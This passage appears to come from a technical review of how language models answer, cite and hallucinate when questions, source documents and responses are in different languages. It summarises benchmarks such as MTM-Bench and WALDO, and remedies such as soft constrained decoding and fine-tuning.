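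The second step is harder to interpret because it removes both the mismatch and the need to read German or Arabic. The test has no version with everything in the user's language, which would separate the two. The differences are also small. GPT-4o gained about 35 of 1,200 questions from translating the relevant articles, and Claude gained almost as much from translating the distractors.

Wrong-language answers were common in the first test but rare in the second. Having some articles in the user's language may help the model stay in that language. The most obvious kind of writing failure was therefore already rare when the stepwise comparison began, which helps explain why writing seemed to matter so little.

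### Scoring meaning and language separately

The benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, MTM-Bench, shows more directly whether the meaning or the language of an answer fails. Each answer gets a 1 or a 0 for semantic correctness (SC), for using the required language (LC) and for following format constraints (CC), such as "one sentence only". Joint success is their product:

JS = SC × LC × CC.

The 27 combinations of languages fall into five classes, and the figures below are averages over the 20 models.

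| Role whose language differs | Meaning | Language | Format | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.920 | 0.975 | 0.910 | 0.829 |
| Instructions only | 0.909 | 0.939 | 0.888 | 0.795 |
| Content only | 0.890 | 0.913 | 0.891 | 0.746 |
| Response only | 0.880 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.694 |
| All three differ | 0.878 | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.705 |

In the content-only class, which matches the Helene question, joint success is 8.3 points lower than when all languages are the same. The language score falls by 6.2 points and the meaning score by 3.0, so most of the added failures involve the language of the answer rather than its meaning.

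Performance drops more when only the response language differs, as when someone gives English instructions about an English email and wants the answer in Chinese. Changing the language of the instructions as well does not lower performance further on average. Twelve of the 20 models did better when all three languages differed than when only the response language did, and seven did worse.

The meaning score varied more with the language of the response than with the language of the content. Averaged over all combinations, it was 0.893 for English content, 0.888 for Spanish and 0.897 for Chinese. It was 0.942 for English responses, 0.885 for Spanish and 0.851 for Chinese.

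Part of that last difference may come from the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, an LLM that graded meaning in two of the three kinds of task. When team members checked a set of mostly difficult cases, they agreed with the automatic meaning score for 96% of English answers but only 89% of Chinese ones. When Zhan and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-4.1, the spread in joint success between response languages shrank from 11.3 to 9.0 points, so most of it does not depend on the choice of judge.

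The response language also affects success more when the model has more to write. In one kind of task, the model extracts a final value, such as the time of a meeting after several corrections. Joint success there was nearly the same for Chinese responses (0.746) and English ones (0.743), because most answers are numbers, times or names. In the other two tasks, the model explains what an ironic text really means or describes a change of plan. The best and worst response languages differed by 16 points in one of these tasks and 18 in the other.

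The benchmark's strict language rule explains only part of the lower joint success for Spanish and Chinese responses. Zhan and colleagues rescored 1,800 descriptions of changed plans, all with English instructions and content, and allowed a few leftover English words. Joint success rose from 0.550 to 0.637 for Spanish responses, but only from 0.525 to 0.527 for Chinese ones. For English responses, it was 0.903 under either rule.

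MTM-Bench includes newer models than the other tests in this section, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 met the language requirement in 94.9% of cases, compared with 79.1% for the much older Llama 3. Stronger models thus still make such mistakes, but less often. The gaps may be smaller for the newer models of late 2026.

### How an answer drifts into another language

Language drift means answering, wholly or partly, in a language other than the one required. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* studies it in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three question sets in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. The models received the relevant passages directly, along with four worked examples in the question's language, and reasoned step by step before answering. In the main comparison, only the language of the passages changed.

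On one of these sets, HotpotQA, Llama answered Chinese questions in Chinese 92.0% of the time when the passages were Chinese, 79.5% when they were Russian, 77.7% when they were Arabic and 68.4% when they were English. It answered English questions in English at least 99.6% of the time, whatever the language of the passages.

Answers that drifted were usually in English, even when the question was in Russian and the passages were in Chinese. The paper therefore describes English as the default that models return to. But on another question set, only 24% of Qwen's drifted answers to Arabic questions with Russian passages were in English. On XQuAD, Aya did almost the reverse, often answering English questions in the language of the passage. The direction of drift seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on whether the model can copy the answer straight from the text.

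The proposed explanation lies in how models generate text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It then continues from the text that includes that token. English tokens are very common in training data, so they tend to start with higher scores, and English passages in the context raise those scores further. Once an English name appears in a Chinese sentence, further English becomes more likely. Step-by-step reasoning gives the model many more chances to switch to English before it reaches the answer.

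This is a plausible hypothesis, but the study did not measure how the probabilities of English tokens change. The indirect evidence is mixed. Many answers began in the right language and switched midway. Adding worked examples improved the answers but also increased drift. For Chinese questions with English passages, the share of answers in Chinese fell from 88.3% to 68.4%. But longer reasoning did not steadily increase drift. With the same combination of languages, 68 to 69% of answers were in Chinese when the reasoning was under 150 tokens, and 73% when it was longer.

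The paper also concludes that drift does not come from poor comprehension. To test this, the researchers translated the drifted answers back into the required language and scored them again with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with the reference. For Llama's answers to Chinese questions with English passages, the score rose from 0.182 to 0.263. The score with Chinese passages was 0.341, so translation recovered about half of the loss. The other half may reflect misreading, differences in wording or flaws in the translation.

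A breakdown of the drifted answers supports this. In 55 to 74% of cases, the main problem was a different form of a name, which doesn't change the meaning. In another 17 to 31%, the answer gave something other than what the question asked for, such as a broader or narrower fact. Drift is therefore mostly a writing problem, but translating the drifted answers would not make all of them correct.

### Steering the model back

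The same paper proposes a remedy called soft constrained decoding. Before generation starts, the system sorts the model's vocabulary into tokens of the required language, tokens of other languages, and neutral ones such as digits and punctuation. At each step it then adjusts the scores before the model converts them into probabilities:

- required language: new score = 1.1 × old score
- neutral: new score = old score
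- other languages: new score = 0.9 × old score

Suppose the model is writing Chinese and the two leading candidates are an English token with a score of 20 and a Chinese token with a score of 18. If we consider only these two, the English token has a probability of 88%. The adjustment lowers the English score to 18 and raises the Chinese score to 19.8, which gives the Chinese token a probability of 86%. An English token can still be the more likely choice if its lead is large enough, so the model can keep a product name in English. The adjustment starts only after the first five tokens because the start of an answer tends to be unstable.

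The method needs no retraining. The figures below compare it with simply telling the model which language to use, on HotpotQA with English passages.

| Model and required language | Answers in that language | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Chinese | 68.4% → 90.6% | 0.182 → 0.306 |
| Llama, Arabic | 85.4% → 96.4% | 0.294 → 0.352 |
| Llama, Russian | 80.2% → 95.4% | 0.333 → 0.422 |
| Qwen, Chinese | 78.0% → 97.4% | 0.331 → 0.376 |
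| Qwen, Arabic | 86.2% → 96.6% | 0.201 → 0.272 |
| Qwen, Russian | 83.2% → 97.2% | 0.240 → 0.329 |

Banning all tokens from other languages worked much less well. For Llama's Chinese answers, it cut the average reasoning length from 104 tokens to 39 and gave a ROUGE score of 0.155, lower than with no intervention. The soft version lengthened the reasoning to 135 tokens. Using other languages for some of the reasoning apparently helps the model reach the answer.

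The soft version seems to do more than undo the effect of the mismatch. Llama's Russian answers scored 0.422 with the soft version and English passages, compared with 0.373 with ordinary generation and Russian passages. Longer reasoning may explain part of the improvement. If so, the method might also help when all the languages match, and some of the gain would not come from reducing drift.

The method also has practical limits. Tokens in Chinese, Arabic and Russian are easy to separate from English ones because the scripts differ, but sorting would be much less reliable for German and English, which share many tokens. The formula also works only if the leading tokens have positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by 1.1 makes a token less likely instead of more. Finally, the operator needs access to the scores, which commercial providers often do not give in full.

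### Why the studies point to different causes

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to writing, and Liu and colleagues to reasoning across languages. Both can be right, because their tasks differ. On XQuAD, small models extract one phrase from one paragraph, which requires little reading ability, and the scoring penalises any wording that differs from the reference. On XRAG, larger models compare or add up facts from two long articles, so small weaknesses in reading are more likely to cause an error. The judges accept paraphrases, so an imperfect German sentence isn't penalised if the fact is right.

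Lu and colleagues measured a loss of 9 to 13 points with translated documents, which suggests that models can have trouble reading evidence in another language. Difficulty with writing cannot explain the loss, because the questions were in English and the judge accepted answers in any language. Some of the documents were in lower-resource languages. In MTM-Bench, by contrast, models read short messages in three major languages, and foreign content lowered the meaning score by only three points.

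Misreading therefore seems to matter little when a model looks up a single fact in a short text in a major language, but it probably matters more when the model has to combine several documents or read a lower-resource language. Writing problems grow with the length of the answer and are smaller in stronger models. None of these studies varied both the number of documents and the response language, so this account rests on comparisons across studies that used different models, languages and scoring rules.

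## Which source a model follows and cites when languages compete

In the experiments so far, the documents either agreed or only some of them contained the answer. Real collections also contain documents that contradict each other, and these may be in different languages. Query-language preference is a model's tendency to follow or cite the source written in the language of the question. Because of this preference, two people who ask the same question in different languages can get different answers from the same documents.

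### An invented festival and an invented war

In an early demonstration, *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) used fictional events so that models could not know the answers from training. They had GPT-4 Turbo write two versions of news reports and stories about a festival and a war. The festival documents describe a planet that is full of minions in one version and full of wonders in the other. The two versions of the war documents take opposite sides.

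The researchers translated everything into English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. They gave each model the two versions in different languages and asked 43 questions in all five languages. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. On average, 42% of the answers came from the document in the question's language and 30% from the one in a different language. Another 9% drew on both, and 20% matched neither.

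Models' preference for the document in the question's language depended on the kind of question. When asked about a fact on which the documents disagreed, models followed the version in the question's language 35% of the time and the other version 12% of the time. The two figures were nearly equal when only one document contained the fact (41% and 40%) and when the question asked the model to choose between the two contradictory facts (29% and 28%). Language therefore affected users most when they did not know that the sources disagreed.

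Sharma and colleagues scored the answers roughly, translating them back into English and then looking for keywords or measuring how similar each answer was to a reference. The models they tested are also old. Later work with real articles and newer models finds a much stronger effect.

### The same two articles, two languages of question

*Where's Waldo?* builds its benchmark, WALDO, from facts added since 2020 to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia but missing from the English article. About 0.3% of the edits passed the filters, yielding 11,888 questions, each in English and in the language of the original article (the "source language"). The researchers tested each model only on questions about events later than its training data that it answered wrongly without documents. This left 5,129 questions for GPT-4o and 968 for GPT-5.5.

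The model always receives both articles, in random order, and only the language of the question changes. In the "missing fact" condition, the English article lacks the answer. In the "conflict" condition, the researchers used a language model to insert a different date, name or number into the English article.

For example, the Chinese article on the footballer Ruud van Nistelrooy says that he became Manchester United's interim manager in October 2024, after the club dismissed Erik ten Hag. The altered English article says September. The researchers ask in Chinese and in English when he took over, and an LLM judge checks whether each answer matches the original fact, October. The agreement gap is

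gap = % matching when asked in the source language − % matching when asked in English.

The gap is the percentage of questions for which a model's answer matches the original fact in Chinese, minus the percentage in English. It widens when a model answers October, the original fact, in Chinese but September in English. It doesn't change when the model gives the same month in both languages, even if that month is September. Across all the Chinese articles with conflicts, GPT-4.1 matched the original fact for 90.9% of the questions in Chinese and 21.6% of the same questions in English, a gap of 69 points.

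The table gives the gap in percentage points. The first two columns of figures are averages over the five source languages.

| Model | Missing fact | Conflict | Conflict, roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 15.9 | 69.0 | −65.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 12.1 | 52.8 | −52.9 |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 18.2 | 52.3 | −45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 50.7 | −52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5 | 51.4 | −52.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0 | 48.3 | −50.1 |
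| Grok-4.3 | 1.3 | 52.4 | −53.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 68.3 | −56.1 |

When the English article merely lacks the fact, the last five models, which the paper classes as closed-source, usually find it in the other article regardless of the question's language. The three open models have gaps of 12 to 18 points, but they are also much smaller, so the gaps may reflect size rather than openness.

When the articles conflict, all eight models have large gaps, averaging 55.7 points. GPT-5.5 has the smallest gap when a fact is missing but the second largest when the articles conflict. It can evidently read the foreign article, so better comprehension alone is unlikely to remove its preference.

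The last column is a control. In the main test, the altered fact is always in the English article, so the gap might come from the alteration or from English itself. The control swaps the facts, so that the Chinese article says September and the English one says October. A model that follows the language of the question would then answer September in Chinese and October in English, which makes the gap negative. A model that always trusted the Chinese article, or always recognised the original fact, would have a gap of about zero in both tests. For all eight models, the gap changed sign but stayed similar in size, as expected if they prefer the article in the language of the question.

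Other checks support this explanation. The gap almost disappeared for the five closed models when both articles contained the same fact. In a 100-question test that added four web pages to the two articles, GPT-5.5 had gaps of 1.3 points for missing facts and 68.1 points for conflicts. Language drift is not the cause, since on average more than 90% of answers were in the language of the question. In tests on the three open models, neither the order of the articles nor the cultural specificity of the topic explained the preference.

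The conflicts are still artificial, and English is always one of the two languages. The altered article keeps the tone of the original, so a model has little basis for choosing between the versions. Real articles that disagree may also differ in their dates, references and level of detail, which a model could use as clues.

### When English or memory also pulls

The language of the sources can also influence the answer. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) hid two contradictory sentences in a collection of up to 34 news articles. For example, one sentence might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band called Cinderfax, and the other might name John Ashwren. They tested 12 models in five languages (English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish). They then swapped the languages of the two sentences and of the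 articles around them, leaving everything else the same. If a model switched from Delcroft to Ashwren after the swap, it had chosen the sentence in the same language both times, so language had decided its answer.

In Östling and Kurfalı's table for the longest collections, language decided 649 of GPT-5.2's 1,200 comparisons, or 54%. Among the other models the share ranged from 10% to 53%, and it was lowest for a model that often failed to find either name. Östling and Kurfalı conclude that other factors decide at least 90% of cases, but that figure appears to rest on the wrong denominator. They compare the count for a single pair of languages with 1,200, which is the total for all ten pairs, although each pair has only 120 comparisons.

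The same data show a preference for English on top of the preference for the question's language. When language decided GPT-5.2's answer, the model chose the English version over the other version 87 to 97% of the time, whatever the language of the question. In such cases, it chose the Chinese version over the other version 69% of the time when the question was in Chinese, and 20 to 33% otherwise. All the articles were originally in English and the invented surnames sound English, which may have favored the English versions.

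The 12 models also showed a strong bias against Russian. They could find names in Russian articles when nothing contradicted those articles, so weak reading of Russian does not explain the bias. The alphabet is not an obvious explanation either, since Chinese, which also uses a non-Latin script, did well. Östling and Kurfalı leave the cause open.

A false passage can mislead a model even when the model can answer the question from memory. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, tested six models in ten languages, giving them a true passage and a false one in different languages. Unlike WALDO, their test includes questions that the models could answer from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered some questions about people, places and things correctly in both languages without documents. On those questions, it was right 79.5% of the time when the question was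 in the true passage's language, but only 37.6% of the time when it was in the false passage's language. Across the six models, the drop ranged from 27 to 42 percentage points.

On true-or-false questions that require reasoning, the corresponding drop was 13 to 28 points. (According to the paper's text, the questions were grouped by what the model already knew, but according to the table's caption, they were grouped by which passages were true. Only the first fits an experiment with one true and one false passage.) The preference can therefore lead a model to repeat a false claim about something it would have answered correctly without any documents.

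### Which document gets the citation

An answer can take a fact from one document and cite another, so citations need a separate test. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) used everyday questions, such as how fingerprint unlocking works on a phone, each with several relevant English documents. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question and cited the documents by number. The researchers kept 792 statements that each had a single citation and passed automatic checks that the cited document was the best match and supported the statement.

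They then gave another model the question, the documents and one of these statements, cut off just after the citation's opening bracket. The model was right if its most probable next token was the number of the cited document. They repeated the test with only the cited document translated and everything else left in English, so any change in accuracy comes from translating that document. The table shows how often the most probable number was right for five of the six models and five of the eight translated languages.

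| Language of cited document | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-3 8B | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.4% | 62.6% | 83.0% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| French | 62.9% | 48.4% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 77.4% |
| Chinese | 59.9% | 49.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Arabic | 59.5% | 47.6% | 72.6% | 78.4% | 67.3% |
| Bengali | 56.6% | 41.3% | 65.4% | 77.9% | 68.8% |
| Swahili | 53.0% | 30.4% | 54.7% | 74.0% | 67.3% |

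Every model did best when the cited document was in English. Qwen-3 8B lost more than half its accuracy when the document was in Swahili, while Gemma-3 27B lost 12 points. The loss was largest when the document was in the middle of the context.

Ki and colleagues interpret the loss as a preference for English, but it is at least partly something else, because the model only has to match a finished English sentence to its source. A model that reads Swahili poorly will fail at this even if it has no preference. The researchers checked the quality of the translations and found no meaningful link with the size of the loss, but a model can still read a good translation poorly.

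The next test put the question and the report into each of the other eight languages. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the question's language and all the others were in English. Chance would produce about 12, since there were four arrangements to compare. If English documents were simply easier to read, they should still have done best. But the statement was also in the question's language, and matching two texts in the same language is easier. The result therefore shows that citations tend to go to documents in the user's language, but not why.

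In a further test, Ki and colleagues paired each of 231 English questions with one relevant Wikipedia passage and one irrelevant passage, which covered a related topic but did not answer the question. Translating only the relevant passage reduced citation accuracy for every model and language, so models cited the irrelevant English passage more often. Translating only the irrelevant passage raised accuracy. Ki and colleagues write in one place that language outweighs relevance, and in their abstract that models "sometimes" sacrifice relevance for language. The abstract's wording is safer, because a fall in accuracy shows only that language influences the choice. For language to outweigh relevance, a model would have to cite the irrelevant English passage more than half the time.

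WALDO is a useful comparison because its models write their own answers and choose what to cite. When the question was in English and the English article lacked the fact, the three open models still cited that article in 33 to 42% of answers. GPT-4o did so in 10% and GPT-5.5 in 2%. Citing an irrelevant document because it is in English therefore seems to be mainly a weakness of smaller or older models.

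This pattern changed when the articles conflicted. GPT-5.5 cited the English article for 80% of English questions but only 10% of questions in the source language. The cited article is probably the one the answer came from, so a reader who checks it would find support for the answer and not learn that another article contradicts it.

### Two attempts to remove the preference

*Where's Waldo?* also tests two ways of reducing the preference, both on the three open models because they require access to a model's internals. The first switches off attention heads, small components that determine which earlier parts of the text a model draws on as it writes. Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. The researchers estimate how much each head contributes to the probability of an answer, and call this contribution C. The score for each head is then

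[C(original answer) − C(altered answer)] for a source-language question
− [C(original answer) − C(altered answer)] for an English question.

In the van Nistelrooy example, a head scores highly if it pushes the model towards October when the question is in Chinese and towards September when it is in English. A head that favours October equally in both languages scores zero. The researchers replace the output of the highest-scoring heads with zeros or with an average that carries no information about particular words.

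The second method is fine-tuning, or further training on examples. The researchers use QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the model and training only a small set of added weights. The simpler version raises the probability of the original answer to English questions. The "contrastive" version also lowers the probability of the altered answer and preserves the right answer to questions in the source language.

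| Agreement gap, in points | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-3 | Aya-Expanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 63.0 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Eight random heads averaged out | 59.4 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Eight selected heads averaged out | 55.9 | 55.4 | 55.0 |
| Simpler fine-tuning | 2.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Removing the selected heads reduces the gap by about 4 to 7 points, only 2 to 4 points more than removing random heads does. The method may have found heads that contribute to the preference, but most of the preference must come from elsewhere in the model. Llama's probabilities changed much more than its answers did. After the removal, the question's language changed the probability of the original answer by 9 points instead of 30, but the agreement gap stayed at 56 points, evidently because the altered answer usually remained more probable.

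Fine-tuning almost eliminates the gap, which falls from 63.0 to 1.5 percentage points in the best result. The paper describes this as a reduction of "up to 61.5%", but 61.5 is the drop in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 98%.

That result is less useful than it sounds because the training examples specify which answer is right. In the main test, the right answer is always in the non-English article, so a model can close the gap by learning to trust that article every time. It would then give English and Chinese speakers the same answer without weighing the evidence.

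The researchers also ran the experiment with the facts swapped, and fine-tuning again nearly closed the gap. Llama then gave the original answer, which was in the English article, to over 89% of questions in either language. The paper does not make clear whether they retrained the models for this run. If they did, the models could have learned to favour the English article instead; otherwise, the models may have learned to detect traces of the artificial edits. Neither skill would help with a real disagreement, where nobody has labelled the correct version in advance.

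### Is it unfaithful to follow the user's language?

Both answers about van Nistelrooy are faithful, since the English article says September and the Chinese one says October. Both would pass a standard faithfulness check and a citation check.

*MLAIRE*'s argument for search results in the user's language applies here too, and a source in that language may also have better information about a local matter. If a model must name one month and has no other basis for choosing, following the source in the user's language is no worse than choosing at random.

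But the model usually doesn't have to give only one version. It could say that the two articles disagree and give both dates. *Where's Waldo?* says that models should reveal such conflicts when the available evidence cannot settle them. Failing to mention the conflict is therefore the more serious fault. Query-language preference makes this worse because it hides a different version from each group of users, and someone who asks again in the same language will probably get the same answer.

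Most of these studies could not show whether a model would report a conflict. WALDO's prompt requires a single sentence citing one document, and its judge marks the answer only as a match or not. Zhao and colleagues allow the model to answer only with a name or with "true" or "false". Ki and colleagues fix the sentence in advance and test only the citation number.

The WALDO results imply that GPT-5.5 reported both versions of the fact each time for at most about a third of the questions, under instructions that discouraged it from doing so. Its gap of 68 points means that, for at least 68% of the questions, its answer matched the original fact in one language but not in the other. If it had reported both versions each time, the judge should have given the same verdict in both languages.

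Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring disclosure, since they treat an answer that draws on both documents as ideal. Only 9% of answers drew on both. But an answer can combine material from both documents without mentioning that they disagree.

Östling and Kurfalı measured this most directly, by counting how often an answer gave both names. With short collections of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both in none of 2,400 cases, but the prompt had told it to answer with only the full name. When they removed that instruction, it gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 cases, or 37%. The instruction therefore explains much of why the model left out the second name, although without it the model still named only one person in 63% of cases.

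Models gave both names less often when the collection was longer. Without the restriction, the smaller GPT-5-nano did so in 12% of cases with 1,000 words of text and in 0.4% with 25,000. All the reasoning models ran at their lowest effort setting, so these figures may understate their abilities. Östling and Kurfalı cite other work in which leading models found about 60% of inserted contradictions when told to look for them.

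When the test was repeated with all the articles in one language, GPT-5.2 gave both names in only 2 of 600 cases with the restrictive prompt and short collections. Models therefore fail to report conflicts even without a language mismatch. The mismatch mainly affects which version the user sees.

*ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt instructing the model to attribute information to particular documents and acknowledge conflicting viewpoints. None of the multilingual studies here combined such an instruction with a change in the question's language, so it is unclear whether it would work equally well in Bengali and English.

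## Unsupported claims and missing answers across languages

Unlike an answer that follows one of two conflicting articles, a hallucinated claim has no source, and neither does a model's answer to a question that the documents don't answer.

Reports that models hallucinate more "across languages" can mean that a model hallucinates more when it works entirely in Icelandic than entirely in English, or that it hallucinates more when the source is in English and the answer is in Icelandic. Only the second case involves a language mismatch, and far fewer studies have measured it.

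### Hallucination rates within a single language

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, measured unsupported claims. They started with Wikipedia articles and 5,000 questions per language whose answers appear word for word in the articles. GPT-5-mini rewrote each correct answer to make it false but plausible, usually by subtly changing a fact, date or number, and listed the characters it had changed. If "May 1974" became "May 1976", for example, the tokens containing the change were labelled 1 (unsupported) and the others 0. Thoresen and Smart then trained a small model on the correct and altered answers to predict these labels. This classifier, MultiWikiQHalluA's main tool, can mark unsupported tokens in new answers.

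The study ran five models on 1,000 test questions in each of four languages. Each figure is the share of answers in which the classifier marked at least one token.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

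The languages rank in the same order for every model, but the classifier may exaggerate the differences. Thoresen and Smart warn that it may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages, and they report its accuracy only for Danish and German (about 90% of tokens in both). The correct answers in its training data are also all copied from the article, so it may have learned to flag any other wording. That would cause more false alarms in Icelandic, where nouns and names change their endings with their role in the sentence, so a correct answer often can't repeat the article's exact form.

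Thoresen and Smart also point out that models split words in lower-resource languages into more tokens, which gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. This explains little of Cogito-Qwen-32B's result in Icelandic, where the classifier marked 18% of the tokens and 18% of the answers. Scattered false alarms would have marked a much larger share of answers than of tokens, so the classifier seems to have marked most of those answers in their entirety.

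*Preserving What Matters* (2026) found almost no difference between languages when the content was the same. Professional translators put the text of about 1,900 screenshots into nine languages, a production system summarised each version in its own language, and an LLM judge scored the summaries. Within each model family, faithfulness varied by at most 0.12 across the ten languages, and all the hallucination scores were between 9.95 and 10.00. Scores so close to the maximum leave little room to detect a difference. Summarising screenshots in groups lowered scores much more, to between 3.6 and 7.0.

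In *Multi-Hall-SA*, Ralethe and Buys (2026) tested whether models can detect false claims, which is a different skill from avoiding making them. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to insert the same error into the English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho versions of South African government statements. One error changed the deadline for claiming unemployment insurance from six months to two years. Four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters then judged 3,500 statements per language, half of them false.

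The average F1 score, which combines the share of errors the models caught with the share of their flags that were correct, was 78 for English, 70 for isiXhosa and 62 for Sepedi, with the other two languages in between. In the South African languages, the models missed 22% of the errors they had caught in English, but wrongly flagged only 5% of the true statements they had accepted in English.

The models were given only the statement, so they had to rely on memory. When Ralethe and Buys added up to five relevant facts from a knowledge base, the average gap between English and the other languages fell from 12.6 to 6.4 points, a reduction of about half, although the abstract gives 59.4%. Some of the gap evidently comes from missing knowledge, which a good document can supply.

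### Czech facts in a Slovak sentence

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) comes closest to isolating the mismatch. Models were given facts about Czech and Slovak people, places and works in the form "subject | relation | object". In one, the Beroun district takes its name from the mining of silver ore. The model had to express one to nine such facts in a natural sentence or two, without adding or omitting anything. The instructions and the answer were both in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany with about 25,000 speakers. Nine open-weight models, with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters, each wrote 11,388 texts.

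Some of the input facts were deliberately false. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is the correct year but unfaithful to the input. Such corrections were rare, and false facts lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05.

The researchers chose Kimi K3, an LLM, as the judge because it agreed well with human annotators and was affordable. It scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the facts and separately for fluency. The scores here are for faithfulness.

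| Models | English | Same local language | Other local language | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion) | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
| Medium | 4.94 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 4.29 |
| Small (under 4 billion) | 4.70 | 4.45 | 4.44 | 1.43 |
| All | 4.87 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 3.46 |

The useful comparison is between the two middle columns. "Same" means Czech facts in Czech and Slovak facts in Slovak, while "other" means Czech facts in Slovak and Slovak facts in Czech. Both columns contain nearly equal numbers of Czech and Slovak texts, so any difference in how hard the two languages are to write cancels out, as in the crossed design of Amiraz and colleagues.

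Switching to the other local language lowered faithfulness by 0.03 and fluency by 0.29. The faithfulness loss is equivalent to one text in a hundred falling from 5 to 2, and the fluency loss to about three texts in ten losing a point. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge instead, the faithfulness loss was 0.09, which is still small.

Fluency probably suffers more because a model writing Slovak from Slovak facts can copy whole phrases. With Czech facts, it has to translate those phrases or leave Czech words in the sentence, and the fluency judge's instructions let it lower the score for untranslated common words.

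Czech and Slovak are about as mild a mismatch as possible, since their speakers largely understand each other. The answers are also short, which leaves little room for unsupported claims. The relation labels in the paper's examples are in English, so even the matching condition mixes languages. Because the instructions and the answer changed language together, the result can't show which change matters.

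Texts in English scored highest, although the facts were in Czech or Slovak. In this task, how well the models write in the answer language evidently matters more than whether that language matches the source.

### When a language failure counts as an unfaithful answer

The average of 3.46 for Upper Sorbian seems to mean that models often distort the facts in that language. But the judge's instructions require a faithfulness score of 1 for any text that is mostly in the wrong language or merely copies the input format. Kimi K3 found such a failure in 36.2% of the Upper Sorbian texts and 0.1% of the English ones. If all of these Upper Sorbian texts scored 1, the average for the remaining 63.8% would be

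(3.46 − 0.362 × 1) ÷ 0.638 ≈ 4.86,

almost the same as for English. More of those remaining texts come from the larger models, so this doesn't show that small models would be faithful in Upper Sorbian if they could write it. It does suggest that most of the loss comes from failures to write the language rather than from false claims.

The judge's error labels show the same pattern. The judge reported hallucinations in 1.5% of the Upper Sorbian texts, compared with 3.1% of the English ones and about 4% of the Czech and Slovak ones. The Upper Sorbian figure is probably too low, because the instructions call for only one error entry when a text is in the wrong language. But even if all the Upper Sorbian texts with reported hallucinations had passed the language check, the rate among texts that passed would be only about 2.4%.

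A Czech sentence whose facts are all correct can therefore get the same faithfulness score as an Upper Sorbian sentence whose content is entirely invented. Although both fail the user, only the Upper Sorbian sentence contains false information.

Poor fluency can lower a faithfulness score even without such a rule. A judge may not match a misspelled or oddly chosen word to the fact in the source, although a native speaker would. Sometimes the lower score is deserved, because a wrong case ending can reverse who defeated whom. But clumsy writing can still be faithful. The large models' Upper Sorbian texts scored 4.85 for faithfulness and only 3.53 for fluency.

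### English articles summarised in 24 languages

A model has more opportunity to invent claims in a summary than in a single sentence. Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, had four open models summarise 200 English news articles in 24 other languages. The instructions were in English, so only the response language differed. An LLM judge using the G-Eval method scored each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including consistency with the article.

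| Consistency | English | 15 higher-resource languages | 6 mid-resource | 3 lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.80 | 4.57 | 4.32 | 4.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.61 | 4.33 | 4.06 | 3.28 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | 4.46 | 4.25 | 4.12 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.42 | 3.65 | 3.09 | 1.26 |

The averages hide large differences within the groups. Among the lower-resource languages, Tiny-Aya-Global scored 4.43 in Khmer and 1.50 in Georgian.

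In one article, the Scottish football club Hibs is about to play Falkirk in the semi-finals of the Scottish Cup. The German summary was correct about this, but the Hungarian one called the match the final, and the Turkish one called the competition a "Champions Cup".

Comparing these summaries with English ones can't separate the effect of the mismatch from the difficulty of writing each language. In a partial control, the model first translates the article and then summarises the translation in the same language. This removes the mismatch from the summarising step, but it didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 4.51, 4.23 and 4.01 in the three groups. Summarising in English and then translating the summary gave almost identical scores.

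All three methods therefore lose about the same amount, which suggests that the loss depends on the target language and not on when the switch happens. However, errors in the translated article could be offsetting some benefit of translating first. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored higher when it translated first (3.29 versus 3.09 in the mid-resource group, and 1.67 versus 1.26 in the lower-resource group). For weak models, the mismatch itself may also lower scores.

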